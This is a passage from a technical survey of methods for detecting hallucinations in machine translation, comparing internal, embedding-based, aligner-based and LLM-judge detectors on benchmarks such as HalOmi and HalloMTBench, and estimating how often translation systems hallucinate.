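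$$c_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

The vector x̃_i is the block's output at position i, T_i(x_j) is the part that comes from input j, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 2) from one input and (1, 0) from another. The output's size is 6, and the two parts are at distances 1 and 5 from the output. Subtracting these distances from 6 leaves 5 and 1, so the first input contributes 5/6 and the second 1/6.

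ALTI+ then multiplies the contributions along each path from an input token to the final layer and adds up the products. Suppose each of two decoder layers takes 40% from the source and 60% from the decoder's own state. The first layer's output is 40% source. The second layer takes 40% directly from the source and 60% from the first layer's output, which adds another 24%, so its output is 64% source.

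Ferrando and colleagues tested the method only on hallucinations they provoked by putting an unknown token among the words already written, which made source contribution fall sharply. Dale and colleagues were the first to try the method on natural hallucinations. They averaged source contribution over all the tokens of a translation and treated low values as suspicious.

When Dale and colleagues used ALTI+ to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations, 67% of the translations they flagged really were fully detached, compared with 31% for Seq-Logprob. When they counted all types of hallucination, the figures were 12.5% for ALTI+ and 13.9% for Seq-Logprob. ALTI+ averages over the whole output, so a few invented words hardly change its score if the rest of the translation follows the source. Dale and colleagues also compared ALTI+ with detectors that measure how similar the source and the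 translation are in meaning, which the next section covers.

A threshold that works for one language may fail for another. In a multilingual model, Ferrando and colleagues found much lower source contributions when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suspect that the model relies less on the source when generating text in a language it has learned poorly. If so, low source contributions in Zulu and Xhosa are a real warning sign, but a threshold set for French could flag a large share of all Zulu translations.

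### A classifier built on contribution patterns

Xu and colleagues' classifier uses how the source's influence shifts from token to token, rather than its total. At each step, the source tokens' contributions form a list of numbers. The classifier cuts the translation into segments of k tokens, averages the lists in each segment, and calculates the cosine similarity between the averaged lists of neighbouring segments. The similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Staticity is the average similarity over all neighbouring pairs.

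With three source tokens, the contributions in a normal translation might change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one segment to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the next, which gives a similarity of 0.26. If the two lists are identical, the similarity is 1 and the decoder is probably stuck.

The classifier has fewer than 400 parameters and takes nine numbers as input: staticity for several values of k, and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. Removing staticity lowered AUROC from 91.4% to 76.6% for German–English and from 96.5% to 80.0% for English–Chinese, while removing the other numbers barely changed it. Calculating the same features from attention weights gave an AUROC of only about 70%, so the classifier's performance depends on how the contributions are measured.

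Apart from missing runs of rare words, the classifier mainly errs by mistaking other kinds of bad translation for hallucinations. It raised the most false alarms on output that was incomprehensible but still matched the source phrase by phrase, followed by incomplete translations.

Hallucinations made up 45% of the German–English test set and 27% of the English–Chinese one, far more than in ordinary use. For a more realistic test, the researchers translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and read the 20 translations that the classifier rated most suspicious, nine of which were hallucinations. Such a shortlist is useful to a human reviewer but contains too many false alarms for a program that blocks translations automatically. When the researchers also required agreement from a second detector, which compares sentence meanings, the pair flagged nine translations, eight of them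 correctly.

### Results on more languages

Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, compared three internal detectors on the German–English corpus and on HalOmi. For HalOmi they used ten translation directions, into and out of English for each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish.

| Detector | AUROC, German–English corpus | AUROC, HalOmi |
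|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 83.4 | 86.7 |
| ALTI+ | 84.2 | 82.3 |
| Combined attention distance | 87.0 | 64.8 |
| All three together | 89.1 | 89.9 |

The attention detector went from first place to last. HalOmi has no separate category for oscillation, which this detector was good at finding, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Dale and colleagues, who created HalOmi, also concluded that judging translation quality from attention is "very fragile". Seq-Logprob did well on both collections, so it is the safer choice for anyone who can use only one internal signal.

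Himmi and colleagues combined detectors by rescaling each score using the lowest and highest values in a sample of translations, then adding the scores with weights based on their rescaled values. The combination had a higher AUROC than any single internal detector on both collections. But on HalOmi its false positive rate was 30.4%, slightly worse than the 28.9% for Seq-Logprob alone.

### The friendly staff

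Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors of their own on the hallucinations in the German–English corpus. One caught 25% of them and the other 61%, and the researchers partly blame the data. They report that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" occurs 104 times as the translation of unrelated source text, and that the corpus in general "looks like synthetic data".

A fully detached hallucination is a translation unrelated to its source. Repetition among the examples is no sign that somebody made them up, because repeated targets in the training data would be expected to cause it. In the experiment with mismatched pairs, the model trained on the same few English sentences with many different sources reproduced those sentences for sources it had never seen. The BLEURT-trained model that returned one hotel review for hundreds of inputs failed in a similar way. Remarks about friendly staff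 are common in hotel reviews, so even correct translations of many differently worded German reviews would repeatedly give a model the same English sentence.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Guerreiro and colleagues found that only 4 of the 44 distinct outputs among the fully detached hallucinations were exact copies of English sentences in the training data. The others contained long strings of words that were frequent in that data, so the model seems to have assembled most of them from common phrases rather than copied whole sentences. The researchers did not report how often the staff sentence occurs in the training data, which would help settle the matter.

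The figure of 104 also needs some care, because if 118 hallucinations include 44 distinct outputs, no single output can occur more than 75 times. Vasileva and Sim worked with 380 examples, more than either published count of hallucinations, so they may have counted translations with two labels twice. They may also have included longer outputs that contain the sentence, such as one that also describes the room as clean and comfortable.

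Their complaint still points to a real limitation. If one sentence accounts for a large share of the fully detached hallucinations, a detector can score very well on that type largely by recognising one failure of one model. The 98% AUROC of ALTI+ is therefore based on fewer independent cases than it seems. This may also partly explain why low source contribution was such a good sign of hallucination here, while Xu and colleagues found slightly higher source contribution in their provoked hallucinations.

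Vasileva and Sim are more convincing about some of the short examples. In one, the model translated the German for "recorded in Brussels in June" as just "Brussels". This translation leaves out most of the source but invents nothing, so it is an omission and not a hallucination in the sense used here.

### Access to the model

All these detectors need more than the finished translation. Seq-Logprob needs the probability of each token, Monte Carlo dropout needs control over how the network runs, and the attention and contribution methods need values from inside the network's layers. Commercial translation services rarely provide any of this. Even Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, had no attention weights at the stage where they check translations, so they used a separate program to match source and target words. An LLM without a separate encoder also has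 no cross-attention, so detectors that rely on cross-attention would need redesigning even with full access to the model.

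## Detectors that compare the source with the translation

A detector that compares the source with the finished translation can check the output of any translation system. It needs its own knowledge of both languages, which usually comes from a network trained on many languages. It can compare the two sentences as wholes or look for words in the translation that match nothing in the source.

### Comparing the meaning of two sentences

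A sentence embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. Cross-lingual networks give similar lists to sentences that mean the same thing, even in different languages. One of them, LaBSE, was trained on a ranking task in which the true translation of each source sentence had to score higher than a set of other sentences by a fixed margin.

The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v are is their cosine similarity:

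$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the source's was (3, 4). A translation with the embedding (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The detector flags translations with low similarity.

In 2022, Dale and colleagues compared LaBSE with the ALTI+ measure of source contribution on the German–English corpus. They also tested LASER, another embedding network, and XNLI, a network that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another. The XNLI detector multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. If a translation adds "because of snow" to a sentence about a late train, it still implies the source, but the source doesn't imply the added reason. If the translation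 implies the source with probability 0.95 and the source implies the translation with probability 0.1, the product is only 0.095.

The table gives each detector's AUROC and its precision, which is the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations when the detector caught 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
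|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Seq-Logprob | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |

LaBSE and ALTI+ detected fully detached hallucinations about equally well, but LaBSE was better at detecting strongly detached and oscillatory ones. LaBSE even outperformed COMET, which uses the reference translation and scored 83.4 over all hallucinations. However, about three quarters of the translations LaBSE flagged were not hallucinations, even though the corpus already consisted mostly of suspicious output.

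Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between the two embedding networks, LASER and LaBSE, to their training, since LASER learned to place translations close together but not to rank better ones above worse ones. LaBSE was the only detector whose scores clearly separated full hallucinations from partial ones and partial ones from all other translations. XNLI scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they are of little use for judging how bad an error is. XNLI also flagged many translations that left something out, because a shortened translation no longer implies the whole source.

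### Eighteen directions instead of one

HalOmi showed how much these results depended on the language pair. Dale and colleagues built it from the output of a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They paired English with five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), in both directions. They also paired Spanish with Yoruba, a combination absent from the model's training data.

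The source sentences in HalOmi were clean test sentences and, for most directions, noisier comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers chose some translations at random and others because detectors rated them suspicious. One professional translator marked the hallucinated and omitted words, and a second reviewed the marks. This left 144 to 197 translations per direction. The researchers stopped the decoder from repeating any sequence of four tokens, so the dataset contains little oscillation.

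*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of the main detectors next to those of its own detector, a word aligner also called OTTAWA. The score is the percentage of translation pairs differing in error severity that a detector ranks in the correct order, so guessing gives 50.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 88 | 70 | 60 |
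| ALTI+ | 78 | 71 | 66 |
| Combined attention distance | 53 | 56 | 49 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 61 |
| BLASER-QE | 89 | 79 | 63 |
| OTTAWA | 91 | 67 | 59 |

LaBSE lost 23 points between the high-resource and low-resource languages, and XNLI fell almost to chance. Dale and colleagues explain that most external networks were trained on too little text in the low-resource languages. The shortage of data that makes a translation model hallucinate therefore also makes these networks worse at detecting the hallucinations.

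Seq-Logprob and ALTI+ did better than LaBSE on the low-resource languages, but only by 4 or 5 points on average, and not in every direction. From English into Manipuri, LaBSE scored 80 and Seq-Logprob 68, while from Manipuri into English, LaBSE scored 56 and Seq-Logprob 70. Each direction had fewer than 200 translations, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

BLASER-QE did best on the low-resource languages even though it is an external detector. It takes embeddings of the source and the translation from SONAR, a network that covers many languages, and a second network uses them to predict how a person would rate the match. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers tuned it on about 123,000 human-rated translations from 24 systems in 62 language pairs. The wide language coverage and the human ratings probably both helped.

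The attention detector performed close to chance at finding hallucinations. In NLLB-200, about 75% of the attention weight in most attention units goes to the end-of-sentence token, which could hide the useful differences. But removing that token and rescaling the rest did not help, so something else must explain the poor performance. The detector was much better at finding omissions, with a score of about 71, which makes sense because the decoder is likely to put little attention weight on a source word it leaves out.

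### Asking a language model

Researchers can use an LLM as a detector by giving it the source and the translation and asking whether the translation contains a hallucination. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) tested eight LLMs this way on HalOmi in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*. They chose the best prompt for each model using the German–English translations, then tested the model with that prompt on the other 16 translation directions.

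They scored yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and FP count the detector's correct and false alarms, and TN and FN count the translations it correctly and wrongly let through. Suppose 10 of 100 translations are hallucinations and a detector flags 12, of which 8 are hallucinations. Its MCC is (8 × 86 − 4 × 2) divided by the square root of 12 × 10 × 90 × 88, or about 0.70. A detector that never flags anything would be right about 90% of the translations, but it is conventionally given an MCC of 0.

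On high-resource languages, Llama 3 70B scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. On low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet was the best LLM but scored only about the same as BLASER-QE. Over all 16 directions, Llama 3 averaged 0.43, 0.05 more than BLASER-QE. If every direction counts equally, these averages imply about 0.23 for Llama 3 and 0.30 for BLASER-QE on the low-resource half, which here includes Spanish–Yoruba.

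The comparison may be unfair to BLASER-QE, which needs a threshold to turn its score into a yes-or-no answer. A threshold chosen on German–English could be too lenient for other language pairs, and BLASER-QE missed many hallucinations in low-resource languages. When Benkirane and colleagues had the detectors rank translations by severity, which needs no threshold, BLASER-QE scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 0.65. But the LLMs had to answer with one of four labels, so they could not rank translations within a label.

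Some scores also depend on very few cases. Only 5 of the 146 English-to-Russian translations contained a hallucination, so one different answer would noticeably change the score.

These LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Words without a partner

A word aligner matches words in a translation with the source words they translate. Unmatched words might be invented, but most aligners are built on the assumption that the translation is sound and try to match every word. Huang and colleagues designed OTTAWA to allow for unmatched words.

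This detector uses LaBSE to give every word an embedding and measures the distance between each source word and each target word. It then adds a "null" word to the source, at the same distance from every target word, normally the median of all the other distances. Optimal transport, which the attention detector also uses, matches the target words to the source with the smallest total distance. Each real source word can be matched to only a limited share of the target words, but the null word can be matched to any number.

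Suppose the German source is "Hund schläft" ("dog sleeps") and the translation is "dog sleeps yesterday", with these distances:

| | dog | sleeps | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hund | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| schläft | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| null word | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The median of the six distances to real words is 0.80. "Dog" and "sleeps" align with their German counterparts, but "yesterday" is closer to the null word than to either German word, so it stays unaligned. Standard optimal transport would have to connect it to the German words. OTTAWA's hallucination score combines the share of target words left unaligned with how strongly the target words connect to the null word. To find omissions, OTTAWA adds a null word to the translation and looks for unaligned source words.

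The null word made a large difference. With the same embeddings, standard optimal transport scored 81 on high-resource languages and 60 on low-resource ones, while OTTAWA scored 91 and 67. With embeddings from mBERT, a multilingual network not specially trained on translation, OTTAWA scored 87 and 56. The quality of the embeddings therefore mattered more for low-resource languages, where good embeddings are hardest to get.

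OTTAWA can also distinguish hallucinations from omissions by scoring them separately, whereas LaBSE gives a single similarity score that drops in both cases. An editor can use the separate scores to decide whether to look for extra text or missing text.

### Adding detectors together

Himmi and colleagues also combined internal and external detectors, using the same weighted sum as for internal ones, in a method called STARE. On the German–English corpus, all six detectors together had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 91.7% for LaBSE alone. The false positive rate fell from 26.9% to 17.1%.

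On the ten high-resource directions of HalOmi, combining all seven available detectors raised the AUROC from LaBSE's 88.8% to 91.2%. The false positive rate was 28.9%, the same as for Seq-Logprob alone. Combining only LaBSE and Seq-Logprob gave an AUROC of 90.4% and a lower false positive rate of 27.5%. But this was the best of all possible pairs on this data, so the gain could be smaller on new translations. Himmi and colleagues did not test low-resource languages, where LaBSE would help less.

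Himmi and colleagues' HalOmi results may also include artificial hallucinations. They describe more than 3,000 translations in these ten directions, nearly 35% of them hallucinated, but Benkirane and colleagues count only 1,537 natural translations there, 194 (13%) of them hallucinated. Himmi and colleagues probably used both the natural translations and those that Dale and colleagues had released from a deliberately disturbed model, in which they cut the output of cross-attention to 30% of its normal strength.

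The disturbance changes which detector looks best. Averaged over all 18 directions, Seq-Logprob scored 79 and ALTI+ 74 on natural translations, but on disturbed ones Seq-Logprob scored 72 and ALTI+ 83. The disturbance weakens the link to the source, which makes ALTI+, a measure of source contribution, look better than it is. The disturbance could also explain why the attention detector reached 64.8% in the tests of Himmi and colleagues but only about 53 on natural translations, although the two scores are calculated slightly differently.

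### Marking the invented words

A sentence-level score can flag a translation for an editor, but it doesn't show where the problem is. HalOmi's word-level labels let researchers test whether detectors could find the hallucinated words.

ALTI+ was best at detecting hallucinated words, with an AUROC of 87% on high-resource languages and 69% on low-resource ones. The model's log-probability for each word scored 73% and 66%, and OTTAWA 78% and 59%. For whole sentences, Seq-Logprob had been better than ALTI+. Log-probability is a weaker guide to single words because it is usually low at the start of a sentence or word, even when the output is right. ALTI+ is less reliable at the end of a word, where source contribution tends to be low because the pieces already written mostly determine the last one.

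Dale and colleagues also tried comparing a token's probability with and without the source:

$$\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

If a token is just as likely without the source, the model may have generated it from learned language patterns rather than from the source. On high-resource languages, the difference between a token's log-probability with and without the source detected hallucinated words better than the ordinary log-probability did. Combining this difference with the other internal signals improved detection further.

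Zhou and colleagues had earlier trained a network specifically to label hallucinated words. Because they had few human labels, they made training examples by having a language model replace some of the words in existing translations, and labelled the replaced words as hallucinated. The multilingual network learned to predict each token's label from the source and the altered translation.

This method needs no access to the translation model, but it does need training data for each language pair. Dale and colleagues decided that building this data for all their languages would take too much work. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) applies the approach to translation from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, into English. It creates training examples by damaging translations, for instance by swapping names, altering numbers or changing who does what to whom. For examples fully detached from the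 source, it samples text at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen.

A labeller trained on such data learns the errors its designers thought of. Natural hallucinations may look different, and the disturbed translations in HalOmi show that artificial ones can mislead researchers comparing detectors. The choice of errors also depends on the definition of hallucination. *Fact over Fiction* treats a swapped name as a strongly detached hallucination, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues, whose categories it cites, kept wrong names separate.

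### Runs of unaligned words

Vasileva and Sim looked for small additions in translations by LLMs. One English source called the faster pace of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a serious danger to the whole world. The Dutch translation was accurate except that it replaced "its" with "North Korea's". The source sentence names no country, and Vasileva and Sim warn that the addition could be politically sensitive.

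One detector aligns the words of the source and the translation, and flags any two or more consecutive translated words with no match in the source. It did well on long additions. In one test set of translations from English into Chinese, Japanese and Russian, it caught all 54 labelled cases, and 89% of its flags were correct. Most of these cases were refusals to translate or comments about the translation, which contain many words with no match in the source.

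The test for additions of only a few words used 197 translations from English into Italian, 22 of which contained an addition. The detector caught 17 of the 22, a recall of 0.77, but raised 59 false alarms, so its precision was only 0.22. According to Vasileva and Sim, the five additions it missed were each one word long. One translation, for example, added "breathtaking" to the description of a balcony's sea view. Flagging single unaligned words would have caught more of these additions, but it produced too many false alarms.

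They also tested a quality estimation model they had trained further on artificial additions. It raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22. Twenty-two cases are too few for precise figures, but the two detectors clearly fail in opposite ways.

Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages. For example, the Italian translation of "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" used "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal") for "get", and the aligner failed to match all three Italian words to the English verb. In another case, "keeping our fingers crossed" became "keep our fingers crossed and hope", and Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether the extra words should count as an addition.

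Extra words can improve a translation by making implicit information explicit, as human translators often do. In output from newer LLMs, the detector flagged "New South Wales" as a translation of "NSW" and "pronto soccorso" (emergency room) as a translation of "A&E", a British abbreviation that many Italian readers would not know. In another example, "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner", which is easier to follow. However, only 3 of the 59 false alarms in the Italian test were strictly of this kind. Poor alignment and looser wording were more common causes.

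The additions "North Korea's" and "Al's shop" both spell out something that the English leaves implicit. If the sentence before the one about missiles had mentioned North Korea, the Dutch translation would have been right, if a little free. A detector that receives one sentence at a time can't check the preceding sentence.

### More human labels

Until recently, researchers had few natural examples in which the hallucinated words were marked. HalOmi has only 2,865 translations. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection more than a hundred times larger, with 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the exact stretches of hallucinated text. Each pair has about 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into training, development and test sets. Chatterjee and colleagues tested baselines on the collection, including automatic translation metrics and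 LLMs.

With that many samples, developers can train a word labeller on human labels instead of artificial errors. They can also set a separate threshold for each of the 38 pairs, rather than applying a German–English threshold to Yoruba.

Even with larger collections, annotators can still disagree about where a hallucination begins and ends. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, found that these disagreements can substantially change the scores. If one annotator marks "Al's shop" and another marks only "shop", a detector that flags "shop" is completely right under the second annotation but only partly right under the first. *Mycelium* proposes a score based on whether one span contains the other. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compared seven span detectors on several kinds of task and called for more reliable annotation and for detectors that are more sensitive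 to subtle errors.

### Why a single word is hardest to catch

One extra word changes the meaning of a long sentence, and therefore its embedding, very little. In an English–Spanish example from HalOmi, the translation adds "de Representantes" ("of Representatives") to the source's description of Newt Gingrich as a former "Speaker of the House". The annotators marked the addition as a hallucination, but the pair's LaBSE similarity was 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.95 for a longer, correctly translated sentence. When the model translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", the added "friend" was a third of the output, and the similarity was only 0.63.

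The Gingrich example also shows how hard it is to agree on labels. The House he led was the House of Representatives, so the translation could equally count as a helpful expansion like "New South Wales". If annotators can't consistently distinguish hallucinations from helpful expansions, a detector trained on their labels won't learn to do so either.

Checking every word also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct words, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a correct twenty-word sentence is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one sentence in 100 contains an invented word, even a detector that catches every invented word would wrongly flag about 18 sentences for each one it flags correctly.

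A substituted word may be even harder to detect than an added one, because an aligner flags words that have no counterpart and can match a substituted word to the word it replaced. If "I come from Tunisia" becomes "I'm from Norway", an aligner will probably match the two countries, because their embeddings are similar. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem with standard aligners, which would match "cat" to "dog". To catch such an error, a detector has to represent the rare word more accurately than the translation model did.

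## How often translation systems hallucinate

Hallucinations are rare for widely used languages, where counts on ordinary text have found a few in every 10,000 translations, or none at all. For languages with little translated text, some systems have hallucinated in more than a tenth of their output. These figures all depend on automatic detectors.

### Multilingual models in 2023

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* covers more than 100 translation directions. It mainly studies M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models from Meta that translate between 100 languages. The three versions have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs. The paper also includes SMaLL100, a 330-million-parameter model distilled from the largest version.

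The researchers had each model translate 2,009 Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. They counted a translation as detached if its ALTI+ source contribution was unusually low, unless LaBSE or a quality estimation network rated it highly. They identified oscillation using the repetition rule of Raunak and colleagues. The table gives the average share of hallucinated translations, with the median across directions in brackets.

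| Model | Low-resource (16 directions) | Mid-resource (38) | High-resource (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million | 15.2% (2.86%) | 0.254% (0.05%) | 0.025% (0%) |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.42%) | 0.110% (0%) | 0.010% (0%) |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.19%) | 0.034% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% (0.57%) | 0.055% (0.02%) | 0.005% (0%) |

The low-resource averages are far above the medians, so a few very bad directions account for most of the hallucinations. The high-resource rates of 0.025% and 0.010% correspond to five and two hallucinations in about 20,000 translations per model.

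The high-resource rates also partly reflect how the researchers set the detector. They chose each model's ALTI+ threshold to flag 0.02% of translations on other high-resource test sets, in line with earlier estimates. The low-resource rates are more informative because they show how many more translations fall below the same threshold. But they may be too high, because source contribution is often lower in these languages even without hallucination, and LaBSE is less reliable for them.

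All four models hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it. The smallest M2M model's rates were 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into it, and the largest model's were 3.2% and 2.5%. Larger M2M models hallucinated less at each resource level, and the researchers conclude that hallucination decreases with size in this family. For translation into English, however, the rate rose with size, from 1.8% to 2.3% to 2.5%.

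Low-resource directions had a larger share of detached hallucinations than the others. Nearly all the hallucinations in translations from better-resourced languages into English were oscillatory. The pattern was similar in 25 directions that did not involve English. Hallucinations were most frequent in those with little or no direct training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, where the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated in nearly half its translations.

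SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than the larger models on low-resource languages. It was trained on the same number of sentence pairs for every direction, so high-resource languages did not dominate. Its decoder also has only 3 layers, compared with 12 in the M2M models, and the researchers suspect that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder. SMaLL100's source contributions were higher, but the detector also measures source contribution, so the comparison could exaggerate SMaLL100's advantage.

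Medical text did not consistently raise the rates. In low-resource directions, the largest M2M model hallucinated in 0.6% of translations of TICO-19, a collection of texts about COVID-19, and in 1.0% of translations of the Wikipedia sentences. Müller and colleagues and Wang and Sennrich had found far more hallucinations on unfamiliar domains, but with small models trained on a single domain. M2M's training data covers many domains, which may explain the difference. TICO-19 is also a mild test of domain shift, since more than half of its test sentences come from Wikipedia, according to the breakdown that Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) give in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*

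The researchers searched the hallucinations for words on lists of toxic terms and found such words almost only in translations from English into low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained toxic text. Different models produced very similar toxic output for several unrelated sources, and the larger models did not necessarily produce less of it. The researchers found exact matches for this output among the translations in the web collections used for M2M's training data. SMaLL100 also reproduced toxic hallucinations from the model it was distilled from, so distillation can pass on specific sentences as well as general weaknesses.

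### Small changes to the input

The same study tested hallucinations under perturbation in translation from English into 31 languages. The researchers misspelled words, changed capitalization or put a common token in front of the sentence. In the published version, they also introduced speech recognition errors. They kept only sentences that every model translated acceptably, and of those only the best-translated fifth. They counted a translation of the altered sentence as a hallucination if it scored below 3 out of 100 on a variant of BLEU. People checked more than 200 translations and found text detached from the source in over 85% of the detected cases.

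The first version of *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reported average hallucination rates below 0.3% for every model at every resource level. Only SMaLL100 hallucinated on high-resource languages. Agarwal and colleagues reported a far higher rate, 73%, after trying many insertions on each sentence. A sentence's original quality hardly predicted whether a small change would ruin its translation.

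This part of the study included ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and later GPT-4. ChatGPT hallucinated in 0.06% of cases for low-resource languages and 0.18% for mid-resource ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. It also failed in different ways, often writing in the wrong language, adding text or not attempting the translation. When the researchers put a stray "it" in front of a sentence about Luxembourg, ChatGPT answered in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese. In another case, it translated the instruction into Lithuanian but left the source sentence, about sharks, in English.

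ChatGPT could still produce a detached hallucination of the older kind. For example, it translated a sentence about the everyday use of Italian into a Croatian sentence about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance. Almost all the LLM hallucinations disappeared when the researchers sampled more translations, so the models could usually translate these sentences.

These results do not include a rate for ChatGPT on unaltered text. The researchers could not run ALTI+ on the GPT models, so they left those models out of their count of natural hallucinations.

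### HalloMTBench

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present HalloMTBench, a test set built around the ways LLMs fail. It contains 5,435 faulty translations from English into 11 high-resource languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Its categories distinguish between failing to follow the instruction to translate and departing from the source text.

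| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment | Untranslated content | Instead of Chinese, the model wrote a paraphrase in English |
| Instruction detachment | Incorrect language | Instead of Japanese, the model wrote Chinese |
| Source detachment | Extraneous addition | The source mentions getting a TV box, and the translation adds that it came from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
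| Source detachment | Repetition | After a correct translation, the model repeated one Chinese character again and again |

HalloMTBench's definition of hallucination covers more than content that the source does not support. It includes a faithful translation into the wrong language, even though such a translation contains no invented content. The benchmark has no separate category for a substituted word.

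Wu and colleagues built the collection in four steps:

1. They sampled 370,000 sentence pairs for each language, about 4.07 million in all, from web text and the materials of a 2024 translation competition.
2. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all the English texts, which gave about 16.3 million translations.
3. Three other LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged the translations. A translation went on to the next step if at least two of them flagged it.
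4. Five professional linguists checked and categorised the flagged translations. Lead annotators reviewed a tenth of each linguist's daily work, and kappa stayed at 0.8 or above.

The four models failed in different ways. Output in the wrong language accounted for 69% of GPT-4o-mini's cases and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's cases were additions. The models mostly confused similar languages, writing Spanish for Portuguese or Chinese for Japanese. There were 1,025 cases for Portuguese and only 51 for Chinese.

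A "wrong language" label can be doubtful for very short texts in related languages, even after a human check. In the example labeled as Chinese in place of Japanese, the source is the phrase "Small arms" followed by two dates, and the model translated the phrase as "小型武器". This is the ordinary term in both Chinese and Japanese, and the two languages write dates in the same way, so a Japanese reader could reasonably accept the translation.

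### Why a third is not the everyday rate

Wu and colleagues then had 17 LLMs, released between October 2024 and September 2025, translate the source texts in HalloMTBench. The same three judges assessed the translations. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Most of the others had rates between 33.6% and about 58%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, reached 84%.

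These rates are high because one of the four original models had already failed on every source text in the test. The rates measure how often models fail on inputs known to cause trouble, and a user translating ordinary text would see far fewer failures.

The comparison between models is also uneven. The 17 models include the four that supplied the failures. Wu and colleagues ran those four at temperature 0 both times, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so each probably repeated many of its own failures. The 17 also include the three judges, and each judge voted on its own translations.

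Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of the additions and on almost 100% of the other cases. But they measured agreement only on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, which the judges had already flagged once, so the check doesn't show how often the judges flag a good translation. If the judges regularly flag good translations, even the 33% figure is too high.

The prompt also affects what a model outputs. Qian and Scherrer found that with one published prompt, some LLMs added explanations to their translations. They wrote two more prompts and used the one that gave the cleanest output. HalloMTBench tests each model with a single prompt, and a different one might change how often models ignore the instruction.

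Dividing the 5,435 cases by the 16.3 million translations gives a more realistic figure of about 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. This is still not a measured prevalence, because the linguists reviewed only the output that the judges had flagged, so the count omits any hallucinations the judges missed. The count also includes wrong-language and untranslated output, so it would be too high under a narrower definition. The overall figure is an average across languages, whose rates range from about 1 in 1,400 for Portuguese to 1 in 29,000 for Chinese.

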